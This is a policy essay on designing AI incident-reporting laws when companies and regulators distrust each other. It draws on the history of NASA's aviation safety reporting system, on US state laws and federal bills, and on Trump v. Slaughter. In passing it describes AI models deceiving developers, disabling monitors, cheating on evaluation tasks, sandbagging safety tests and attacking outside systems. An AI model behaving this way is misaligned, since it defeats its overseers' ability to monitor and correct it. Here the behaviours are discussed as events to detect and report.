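With the earlier numbers (D = 10, M = 200, F = 50 and p = 0.3), a company that sees no risk of partisan use reports any event with at least a 47% chance of qualifying. If it sees a 5% risk, it reports only events with at least a 93% chance. Vagueness and distrust therefore make each other worse. A company that might accept a 5% political risk to comply with a clear duty won't accept it when unsure whether the duty applies.

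The company's estimate of r also depends on who will interpret the law. An ally of the administration has little reason to report, because it can expect officials to read "materially increased" generously. A critic can expect a harsh reading, which would normally push it to report, but it also has more reason to fear what officials would do with the report. If it doesn't report and the event is later discovered, officials can say with hindsight that the model was obviously deceptive and the risk obviously greater. New York's law excuses a misleading statement about risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but this exception doesn't cover missed reports. The fine, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, is small for a large developer, which would be harmed far more by an official finding that it hid a catastrophic risk.

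Companies also have a reason not to report an event just to be safe. The form requires them to explain why the event qualifies, so a company using the deception category has to state in writing that its model deceived it and that catastrophic risk has materially increased. It can't simply describe what happened and leave the classification open. States could easily fix this by letting developers file a report without conceding that the law requires one.

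Vague terms are useful because legislators can't list every way a new technology might fail, and a broad phrase can cover failures that nobody foresaw. Companies and regulators that trust each other can work out the meaning together, often in a phone call before anyone files a report. But a company that distrusts the regulator won't call, because asking whether an event must be reported reveals that it happened.

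Arnold and Llerena object to these terms for a different reason. Investigators often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or whether an event signals greater danger, without the information that reporting is supposed to produce. They would have laws require reports of deception and loss of control, but also of events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that demonstrate a failure of safety or security. This would bring in many more useful reports. But "unexpected" depends on what the company expected, so a hostile official and a defensive company could dispute that word just as they dispute "deceptive".

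### Observable triggers

A reporting trigger suited to political distrust would rest on facts that opponents could both confirm from the same logs. Three possible triggers are a model accessing an outside system without the owner's permission, weights leaving their secure storage without authorisation, and a model disabling a monitor that should have been running. Nobody would need to decide what the model intended or how much the event had raised the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident would clearly have qualified, and so would the October example.

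These triggers are equally clear, but some are easier to evade than others. The victim of unauthorised access to an outside system may notice it, as Hugging Face did on its own, and a developer that expects its victim to speak up has little to gain by staying silent. The victim could also file a report itself, because the portal Cal OES runs under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* accepts reports from the public. Under the present definition, however, Hugging Face could not have said on 16 July whether the attacking model had deceived its developer, because it did not know who the developer was. By contrast, no outsider would notice a disabled monitor, and a clear reporting rule does not make its discovery more likely.

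One objection is that such triggers would flood the recipient with reports. The evaluation organisation METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks. If a developer ran a million agent sessions a day and a model disabled a monitor in one of every 100,000, there would be ten events a day, or more than 900 a quarter. Few offices could read that many reports properly.

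But the recipient doesn't need a separate report for each one. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports and would let companies anonymise and aggregate them. A quarterly table could list the number of disabled monitors alongside the number of sessions, which would show how often monitors are disabled relative to use. Developers could then reserve rapid individual reports for stolen weights and events that reach someone else's systems. The rule would also need to define a single incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and counting each agent separately would produce about 700 reports of one event. The European Code already lets a developer combine similar incidents that occur close together.

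Companies could also game observable triggers. A developer could give its models such broad permissions that nothing they did counted as unauthorised, so the law should ask whether the owner of the outside system gave permission. It could label risky work an evaluation, so any exemption for tests should end where the developer's own systems end. Or it could install fewer monitors, leaving less for a model to disable. Only a required minimum level of monitoring would directly address this incentive not to look. The European Commission also wants companies to track events in advance because, as the law firm act legal explains, evidence of what led to an incident is often lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident.

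The more serious weakness is that a list of observable events will miss some important ones. A model may deliberately do badly on a safety test without disabling a monitor or touching an outside system. One solution is to keep the deception category but penalize companies only for failing to report events on the observable list. Companies would then report doubtful cases voluntarily, and officials could not accuse them of breaking the law over an honest disagreement about deception. The drawback is that a company could conceal a model's subtle deception without penalty, though the present wording already makes that fairly easy.

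The list would also go out of date. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have narrowly defined authority to revise it, which makes sense technically but lets whoever holds office decide which companies have something to report. Legislators could borrow a safeguard from the FRONTIER Act. The official in charge may raise the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but each change takes effect at least 180 days after publication and applies only to later obligations. If the same rule governed the list of reportable events, no official could change the list to cover an incident that had already happened.

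### Short notices and full reports

Companies and their opponents can both exploit reporting deadlines politically. A company that discovered an incident on 20 October 2026 could lawfully have waited until 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, to tell California. A 72-hour limit would have required the report by 23 October. The shorter limit leaves companies less room to time a report, but it also gives officials a hurried account just before a vote. Three days is little time to establish why a model did something, and opponents could later present every correction as evidence that the company had lied.

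Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company file a brief notice first and a thorough report after it has dealt with the event, at least where reporting quickly would delay the fix. This also helps when the two sides distrust each other, because a notice limited to facts that can be checked in the logs, such as the date, the systems affected and whether the danger continues, gives the company less room for spin and officials less to quote. The analysis of causes can follow weeks later, when there is evidence for it. This works best when observable events trigger the report, because a company cannot file a factual notice if it must first decide whether its model was deceptive.

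## Giving reports to a neutral body: the aviation example

Officials can use even a short, factual notice against the company that sent it. American aviation faced a similar problem in the 1970s. Pilots distrusted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine them or suspend their licences, so reports went instead to a neutral body with no power to punish.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood the air traffic controller, and their chart showed the altitude limits poorly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United through its new internal reporting programme, and the airline warned its other pilots. Someone also notified the FAA, according to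 NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), but there was no established way to warn pilots at other airlines. Linda Connell, who later ran the reporting system that grew out of the crash, recalls in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that the FAA "said it didn't know what to do with the information".

In spring 1975 the FAA started its own Aviation Safety Reporting Program and promised to waive punishment for most people who reported. Connell says it received no reports in six months. A few may have arrived, because Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, says reports later increased about tenfold under NASA, but the programme had failed either way.

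Pilots stayed away because they feared that the FAA would punish them and distort the evidence to suit itself. From 1968 to 1971, the agency ran a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft. It revoked the scheme's immunity after about a year, reports fell dramatically, and the FAA abandoned the scheme. Eisenbraun adds that people who had supplied data for an FAA study of near collisions believed that the agency had manipulated or omitted some of it.

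Connell says that the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that a reporting system would not work if the FAA received the reports. The union proposed NASA, which employed researchers on human error and had no power over pilots. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work on 15 April 1976. The main aviation organisations agreed to recommend it to their members only after obtaining two changes, which kept the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft out of the database. Connell also thinks it mattered that the founding documents named NASA instead of promising "some 'third party'", because pilots knew from the start whom they were being asked to trust.

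### What happens to a report

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's current rules describe the following process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else fills in a form, nearly always online. One section, the identity strip, holds the sender's name and contact details.
2. NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts screen it within five working days. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. The FAA gets both kinds too, and the sender's name stays on them.
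3. If the report describes a hazard that someone should fix, NASA sends an alert without identifying details to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA.
4. Analysts group reports of the same event and choose which to study in depth. They may telephone the sender to ask what happened and why.
5. They remove everything that could identify the sender and return the identity strip, which serves as the sender's proof of having reported. NASA keeps no copy.
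6. The coded report enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

NASA therefore has the sender's name only while it might need to ask questions. After that, a new administration with different intentions could not get the name from NASA's files.

A case from the 1970s shows why it helps to collect reports in one place, since a single report might seem to show only a careless or unlucky pilot. A controller at Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet on a moonless night. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report NASA had received, so it told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

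NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. Connell, in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, explains that NASA's reporting system does not monitor or demand fixes because even a subtle perception of bias could make people less willing to report. Its alerts can still embarrass the government. Pilots complained to NASA about blinding reflections from an FAA-approved solar power plant in the California desert, and the plant's mirrors were eventually moved.

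The system received about 400 reports a month when it began. NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) lists 11,992 reports and 35 alerts for June 2026, or roughly one alert for every 340 reports. The total since 1976 had passed 2.3 million by April, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, gives an upper estimate of 126,000 aviation reports a year, about 85% of which airlines forward from their own reporting programmes. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report at that volume, which suggests that a custodian for AI incidents need not be expensive.

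These numbers are a poor measure of how safe flying is. NASA does not investigate most reports, and many events go unreported, so the FAA advises against using the data to measure trends. It does consider the data useful for finding hazards that deserve further study.

### Protection from use and protection from punishment

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, a lawyer who directed the system from 1980 to 1996, distinguishes two kinds of protection that senders get. The first is a use limit, which he calls "use immunity". The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The second, "transactional immunity", spares the sender a penalty even if the FAA learns about the violation from another source.

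The second protection has conditions. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular now in force, the agency will not impose a fine or suspend a certificate if all four of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows the person to be unqualified or incompetent.
- No earlier FAA enforcement action has found that the person broke aviation law or regulations within the five years before the event.
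- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver does not apply to air traffic controllers who have a separate programme of their own.

A pilot who reports to NASA can escape the penalty without being cleared of the violation. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, a controller tells the FAA, and the pilot has sent NASA a report in time. The FAA can still investigate and formally find a violation. The pilot can show the stamped identity strip and keep the licence, but the finding stays on record. If the pilot strays again three years later and reports that too, the FAA can impose a suspension, though it still can't use either report as evidence.

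The meaning of "inadvertent" is also open to dispute, so pilots who report borderline conduct can't be sure of relief. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent.

Reynard thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without relief from penalties, but he considered the use limit essential. The earlier cost comparison supports his view, since waiving a company's ordinary loss did little to offset its fear of partisan use. A custodian and a use limit address that fear directly.

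### The 1979 dispute over immunity

The original waiver was much broader. If anyone filed a timely report about an event, everyone involved in it escaped punishment. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether a report existed, and it dropped the case if one did.

In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end this "blanket immunity" while keeping reports anonymous. He said the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that the waiver had blocked another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought the system was expendable because his regional directors all said it had taught them nothing significant. He objected in principle to letting someone break a safety rule in full public view and go unpunished because they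 had filed a form.

Aviation groups admitted some abuse but argued that it was small compared with the benefits. Representative John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, examined the blocked cases. About 28% had failed because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA in time, he found, and another 40% involved shortcomings in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. NASA checked about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found that only 175 matched a report. In 21 of those, the waiver did not apply, but FAA staff apparently did not know this and dropped the cases.

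Bond's critics had the better case on the numbers, but his objection in principle was harder to answer because the old waiver protected people who had reported nothing themselves.

Suspicion of the FAA made the argument worse. John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, warned that no pilot would supply details and "then have the FAA build a case against him". But under Bond's proposal, the FAA still would not have seen the reports. Others suspected Bond's motives. A trade magazine noted that NASA had just used the reports to contradict the FAA's projections of near collisions, and a safety consultant, Frank Munley, told Congress that the FAA seemed to want a weaker system to avoid such conflicts. The pilots therefore still feared that the FAA would distort evidence, even after the move to NASA.

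Bond gave way after a congressional hearing and worked out a compromise with the system's advisory committee, which includes pilots, controllers and other users. From July 1979 the waiver protected only people who had filed reports themselves and could prove it. It no longer covered people with an earlier violation, and the FAA could complete its investigations. The compromise also strengthened protection for people who reported, by making the ban on using reports for enforcement a federal regulation. Shifting the burden of proof spared NASA from having to answer the FAA's questions about who had reported, because pilots could produce their own strips.

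Eisenbraun worried that reports would decline or change in character. But the cumulative total rose from about 17,000 at the time of the dispute to more than 338,000 by 1996, an average of roughly 19,000 a year. Growing awareness and air traffic may explain much of that increase, so immunity may still have mattered. Even so, the system's survival shows that reporting can continue after a cut in immunity if confidentiality stays intact. Reynard believed that the broader waiver would eventually have ended the whole programme, which suggests that an AI regime with very generous immunity could be an easy target for the next administration.

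### When the airlines' own programmes lapsed

American Airlines started the first Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) in 1994, and by the end of 2008 there were nearly 170 programs at more than 70 companies. Employees report to a committee made up of the airline, the union and the FAA. The committee reviews what happened and plans a fix, and training normally replaces punishment. Unlike NASA, the airline and the FAA can punish the person who reports, so the system depends on their promises not to.

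Those promises failed at four airlines. Delta's pilots lost their programme in late 2006, and pilots at American, Comair and US Airways lost theirs in late 2008. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) explains that the airlines and unions supported the programmes but disagreed about when an airline could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake. Pilots complained that the airlines were separately investigating events already reported to the committees, according to eTurboNews' *Delta says it rejoins US airline safety program*. NBC DFW reported that American's union accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for unintentional mistakes.

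American's managers said the programme had worked well. They had offered to drop discipline for lapses that did not involve reckless behaviour, according to *Much-lauded American Airlines safety program likely ends next month*. But the two sides were also negotiating a labour contract. Levin reports in *Three airlines drop self-reporting safety program* that several safety experts and the FAA's acting chief accused both of letting politics and bargaining get in the way of safety.

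The programmes' structure made such a breakdown easy. Each one expired every two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA unanimously renewed it, so either side in another dispute could use safety reporting as leverage. A pilot who had trusted the programme for a decade could lose its protection when it expired, even if no safety rule had changed.

The programmes came back through new agreements. Delta's pilots regained theirs in January 2009, after more than two years without it, on terms similar to those at Northwest Airlines, with which Delta had merged. American and its union reached a deal in March that gave pilots "the protections needed" and kept the "programme fundamentals" the airline required, according to a memo obtained by FlightGlobal. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF Praises Reinstatement of American Airlines ASAP* (2009) called American's the last big programme to return.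 But in August 2010 the union for Comair's mechanics left their programme, saying it no longer had "any faith" in how it would be run (AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010)).

Safety experts drew different lessons. William Voss, the foundation's president, wanted to abolish the two-year renewals because they made it too easy to derail a programme. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, wanted to keep some form of renewal. He argued that the people in charge change and new ones have to earn trust again.

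Both points apply to AI. If a reporting channel expires during an election campaign, each side has an incentive to hold out for something else before renewing it. But making the channel permanent binds companies to officials they have had no reason to trust. One compromise would be to review the terms regularly but keep the old ones in force until everyone agrees on new ones.

Courts were a separate threat to the reports' confidentiality. In August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. A federal judge later upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports. The promises that the airline, the union and the FAA had made to one another did not bind the court, and the judge reasoned that Congress could have made the reports confidential but never had.

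### How well the example fits AI developers

NASA (2017) estimated that 1,139,795 people could report to ASRS, which makes it fairly easy to keep any one of them anonymous. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so removing a company's name from a report may not conceal its identity.

A more basic difference is that ASRS takes reports from individuals, according to NASA's filing. A pilot has a licence to protect and often a colleague in the cockpit who may report first. Airlines that want to disclose their own violations use a separate Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which sends the reports to the regulator, the FAA. That program is the closest aviation equivalent of a developer reporting on itself, so ASRS is a better model for a channel used by engineers than for one used by their employers.

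The aviation system's immunity would also work poorly for companies. Many pilots could go five years without a violation, but a developer running a million agent sessions a day might not. After one official finding of a violation, the company would lose its protection for five years, however candid it was.

ASRS and the state AI laws also cover different kinds of events. ASRS collects reports of near misses and does not protect reports of accidents, while the state laws mostly cover events that have already harmed someone. A custodian could therefore work alongside those laws and collect reports of the events they leave out. In the October example, the disabled monitoring program would be a good subject for a report to a custodian, while a death would still be reported to the state.

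Political distrust is a harder problem. Pilots mainly feared punishment by one agency, and giving their reports to another agency largely removed that danger. An AI developer may fear losing a government contract, facing an export control or appearing in a campaign advertisement. Any of these could happen if someone with a motive saw the report, even if the body that received it had no power to punish. Few politicians could gain anything from a pilot's mistake about altitude, but a frightening AI incident could help or hurt the case for regulation just before a vote. Moving reports to a custodian reduces this risk only if the custodian is independent of politicians.

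NASA's independence is limited. It is a federal agency whose head the president appoints, and the money for ASRS comes from the FAA, the agency that pilots distrusted. Connell said in 2018 that funding had been flat since 1997, although the number of reports had doubled in the previous ten years. A budget that never grows will slowly weaken a custodian, even if nobody attacks it openly.

NASA failed in another way in 2007, when it refused the Associated Press's request for the results of a pilot survey. Over nearly four years in the early 2000s, its interviewers had telephoned about 24,000 pilots to ask how often they encountered hazards such as near collisions. A senior official explained that releasing the results could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. After the refusal became public and Congress held a hearing, NASA released an edited version on the last day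 of the year.

The survey was separate from ASRS. NASA had protected the industry's reputation at the public's expense, though it had not exposed any pilot. About five years earlier, NASA's paper *ASRS*, a defense of confidential reporting, had argued that the agency "is not tempted to filter the data" to anyone's advantage because it has no interest in enforcement. The episode showed that an agency can have other reasons to filter, such as sympathy for an industry or fear of a public row.

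A custodian of AI reports would be more tempted to slant its summaries, because both a reassuring summary and an alarming one would please somebody powerful. The public ASRS database only partly limits discretion over summaries, since analysts choose the roughly 7% of reports that go into it. An advisory committee offers another check. NASA shows proposed policy changes to the ASRS committee before making them, and an AI version of the committee could include rival developers and people whom both parties had chosen. Each member would have a reason to object if the custodian began to favour the others.

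## Which government offices receive AI incident reports

NASA won pilots' trust largely because it had no power over their licences. By contrast, every office that receives AI incident reports is closely connected to an official who can penalise the company, and elected politicians or their appointees choose who runs the office. The table lists the recipients named in laws already passed.

| Recipient | Who chooses and can remove its head | Who can penalise the company | Where reports may go next |
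|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Governor, with state Senate confirmation; the governor can dismiss at will | Attorney general | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | It answers to a superintendent whom the governor appoints with state Senate consent and can remove | Attorney general; the office itself for some paperwork failures | Any other government body |
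| Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general, jointly | Governor appoints the agency's head with state Senate consent and can remove for incompetence, neglect or malfeasance; voters elect the attorney general | Attorney general | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies |
| European AI Office | European Commission | European Commission | National authorities; other countries under confidentiality agreements |

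### The state offices

California separates the office that receives incident reports from the official who handles penalties. Under the State of California's *California Emergency Services Act*, the director of emergency services serves at the governor's pleasure. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that penalties fall to the attorney general, whom voters elect separately. This resembles the split between NASA and the FAA, but the separation is weak. Either official may send reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, according to the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack.

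Through the same portal it uses for incident reports, the office also receives large developers' summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Those summaries may describe models that nobody outside the company has seen. Governor Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so another governor's appointee will soon hold whatever a company files in December 2026.

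New York assigned incident reports to a new office within its financial regulator. According to the New York State Senate text, the office can add reporting requirements by regulation and can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement of its ownership and contacts. It can choose to pass incident reports to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general, who can sue over unreported incidents. Large developers pay the office's running costs. This protects it from the slow budget squeeze that NASA's reporting system suffered, although critics of the industry may dislike a regulator that the industry funds.

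Illinois does not separate the office that receives reports from the one that enforces the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*), requires a developer to send each report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties. The company's potential opponent in court therefore sees the report as soon as it arrives. One advantage is that a governor's appointee cannot quietly bury a report that a separately elected official also holds.

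Democratic governors signed all three laws, and attorneys general are politicians who may seek higher office. Two New York attorneys general, Eliot Spitzer and Andrew Cuomo, later became governor. A company allied with the Trump administration therefore has reason to be wary of the officials who read its reports, even if none of them has misused one.

Staffing can also cause suspicion, because few people understand frontier models well. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) advises California on putting SB 53 into practice. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and an office without such people could not judge the reports it received. But a rival developer could reasonably wonder how well the person reading its report knows people at competing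 companies.

### Federal channels

No federal law specifically requires frontier developers to report AI incidents. If Congress passes one, the reports would most likely go to the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. The department also controls exports, and it used that power against Anthropic in June 2026.

That episode shows what can happen without a defined recipient. The warning about Anthropic's model Fable came from Amazon. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* describes Amazon's findings about a way round the model's safeguards, and a call from its chief executive, Andy Jassy, that reportedly helped send the administration "into a panic". To assess the findings, Anthropic brought in an outside security researcher who had helped set up the Defense Department's programme of rewards for finding software flaws. The administration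 then cast the researcher as a "radical Democrat". A formal channel would have given Anthropic a known official to answer and a record of what Amazon had reported, though it would not have prevented the administration from labelling the researcher this way.

An executive order of June 2026 calls for a vulnerability clearinghouse, which officials were still setting up that month. It would probably sort reports of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in the material a model reads). Axios reported doubts about whether the government still had enough cybersecurity staff after several departures from the White House and the sidelining of the main federal cyber agency.

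Because the clearinghouse is based on an executive order, a president can change who runs it or close it without asking Congress. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration created in 2022 to investigate major cyber incidents, was similarly vulnerable. Its 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft identified failures and led to changes, but in January 2025 a departmental memo dissolved the board while it was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a breach of American telecommunications companies. A developer deciding whether to trust the clearinghouse has to consider who would get its files if it closed or came under new management.

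The same June order called for a voluntary framework that lets the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). A company can't estimate the risk of sharing a failure if it doesn't know which officials see the test results. Hiding that isn't justified, even if there are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret.

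The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, relies mainly on companies' internal measures. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). A safety team may well be the first to learn of an incident, but unless the coming standards require companies to report incidents, the government would learn of it only if the company chose to report it.

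Three proposals in Congress would go further, and each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in what the regulator could do to a company that had just reported a failure:

- The July text of the FRONTIER Act sends incident reports to a new under secretary for AI security. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote or a fixed term, and the bill provides no money for the office. The under secretary could not demand documents, but the secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
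- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If developers also reported incidents to the new regulator, they would be admitting failures to the body that decides on their next product.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator might see an incident before managers had decided whether to report it.

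None of these bills is law. Any that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, and a Republican president will be able to veto what they pass.

### Washington against the states

Federal politicians tried to block state AI regulation before any state required incident reports. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to report information, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. New York enacted the first version of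 its RAISE Act the same month (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)).

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The state reporting duties therefore stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from regulating developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors' summary named the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would override. The text did not tie this ban to the new federal duties, so if a court had struck down the duties, the ban could have survived and left developers with nobody to report to. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

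Opinion on preemption doesn't divide simply by party. Anthropic, which David Sacks accused of pushing for state regulation, circulated a bill in Congress that would override some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The states have planned for a federal reporting rule. A state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent if its incident reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. The state then treats a developer as complying if it declares that it will follow the federal rule, but a developer that fails to meet the federal rule also breaks the state law. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require comparable independent audits. New York alone requires the developer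 to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.

Those copies matter because a developer may withdraw its declaration. If the federal government adopted an equivalent rule, a company on good terms with the administration could report only to federal officials, while a critic of the administration kept reporting to the states. The two could switch after the next presidential election. California and Illinois would then hold mostly the reports of companies that distrusted the federal government, and their records, unlike New York's, would give a skewed picture of which developers had problems.

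A report made only to a state can still reach federal officials, since all three states may forward it. Arnold and Llerena want states to do so more often. They argue that reporting an incident to a state agency with little authority carries the burden of reporting without most of the benefit, and that states often lack the expertise, resources and political legitimacy to handle threats to national security. They object in particular to state limits on sharing companies' assessments of internal use. Illinois restricts access to these assessments to staff with a specific need to know, and it may forward only incident reports.

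This argument is strong when an incident threatens people outside the company, because a state emergency office can't do much about a model attacking networks across the country. It is weaker for routine assessments of unreleased models. These would reveal a great deal about a company's plans to a hostile federal official, and the company could make them vaguer if it knew who would receive them. Forwarding reports of urgent incidents by default and routine assessments only for a stated reason would serve most of Arnold and Llerena's purpose.

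### What the Supreme Court left of independence

Sending reports to a federal office that no president controlled might satisfy both sides. For ninety years, Congress tried to create such offices by setting up commissions whose members the president could fire only for a good reason. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) mostly ruled out that approach.

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had protected such commissioners.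 Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive powers when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must be free to dismiss those who use these powers because the Constitution gives them to the president.

On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A new AI incident office could hardly claim a similar history.

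The Court left narrow room for independent agencies. It accepted that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" need not be under the president's control, and that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work. It cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An office that took voluntary reports, removed names, looked for patterns and informed Congress would have a fair chance of qualifying. If it wrote rules about what companies must report or fined those that didn't, it would resemble the FTC and be less likely to qualify.

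The power to demand documents is hard to classify as executive or legislative. Roberts called investigative powers "quintessentially executive", but the contrast with the power to sue suggests that some investigation merely aids Congress. The Court also said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties. Even an office that only checked whether companies had filed their mandatory reports might be exercising executive power by that definition.

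Congress could try to avoid the problem by requiring reports by law and leaving enforcement to the Justice Department, so that the independent office had no power to punish. But the department would need to know who had failed to report, and if the office told it, companies would start to see the office as part of the prosecution. Voluntary reports of near misses fit an independent federal office much better than mandatory reports of serious harm.

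A misjudged design could also hurt companies that relied on it. When the Supreme Court has found officials' job protection unconstitutional, it has usually removed the protection and left the agency in place. A company might report to an independent office in 2028 and learn in 2030 that the president now controls the office and its files. Congress could guard against this by requiring the office to destroy or return identifying records if a court struck down its independence.

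The office could also be in the legislative branch, for example in the Government Accountability Office. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. But Congress has its own politics. Roberts noted in *Slaughter* that independent agencies are insulated "from the President" but "not from politics", and that they often become more subservient to Congress.

Procedural rules may protect reports better than commissioners' job security does. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies, and that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. On a commission balanced between the parties, a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the minority. If the rule covered every decision, a president could paralyse the commission by firing the minority members, and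 urgent safety warnings would stop. Congress could instead require a supermajority only for releasing a company's name or passing an identifiable report to another agency. The commission could then still issue warnings if the minority seats were empty, but it could not make those disclosures.

States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the federal Constitution's rules about the president. California could let several officials share in choosing who receives AI reports, just as the governor, the attorney general and the leaders of both legislative chambers share the appointments to its privacy agency's board. None of the three state AI laws does this.

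### Europe and China

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which appoints its head and can move its officials to other posts. The institution that receives incident reports can therefore also demand information from a developer, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model. The office is attractive to an American company that fears the US government because no American politician controls it, but American officials might resent a foreign government learning first about a failure in an American model. The US government may also receive the report, because the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision.

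People can also suspect the office that receives reports of using them to mount attacks. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their software and network products to its industry ministry within two days, often before a fix exists. The rule also forbids sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, a serious flaw in software used worldwide, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the software. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

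Two pieces of evidence suggest that intelligence services benefit from the rule. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of Hand*, traced sharing arrangements that lead from the ministry's database to organisations tied to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that hacks foreign targets. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* found that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and judged that this probably reflected the rule's first full year. The evidence shows a plausible route and suggestive timing, but it does not connect any particular report to any particular attack, and hackers also find flaws on their own. Detected attacks using unknown flaws also reached a record worldwide in 2021, for reasons that went well beyond China.

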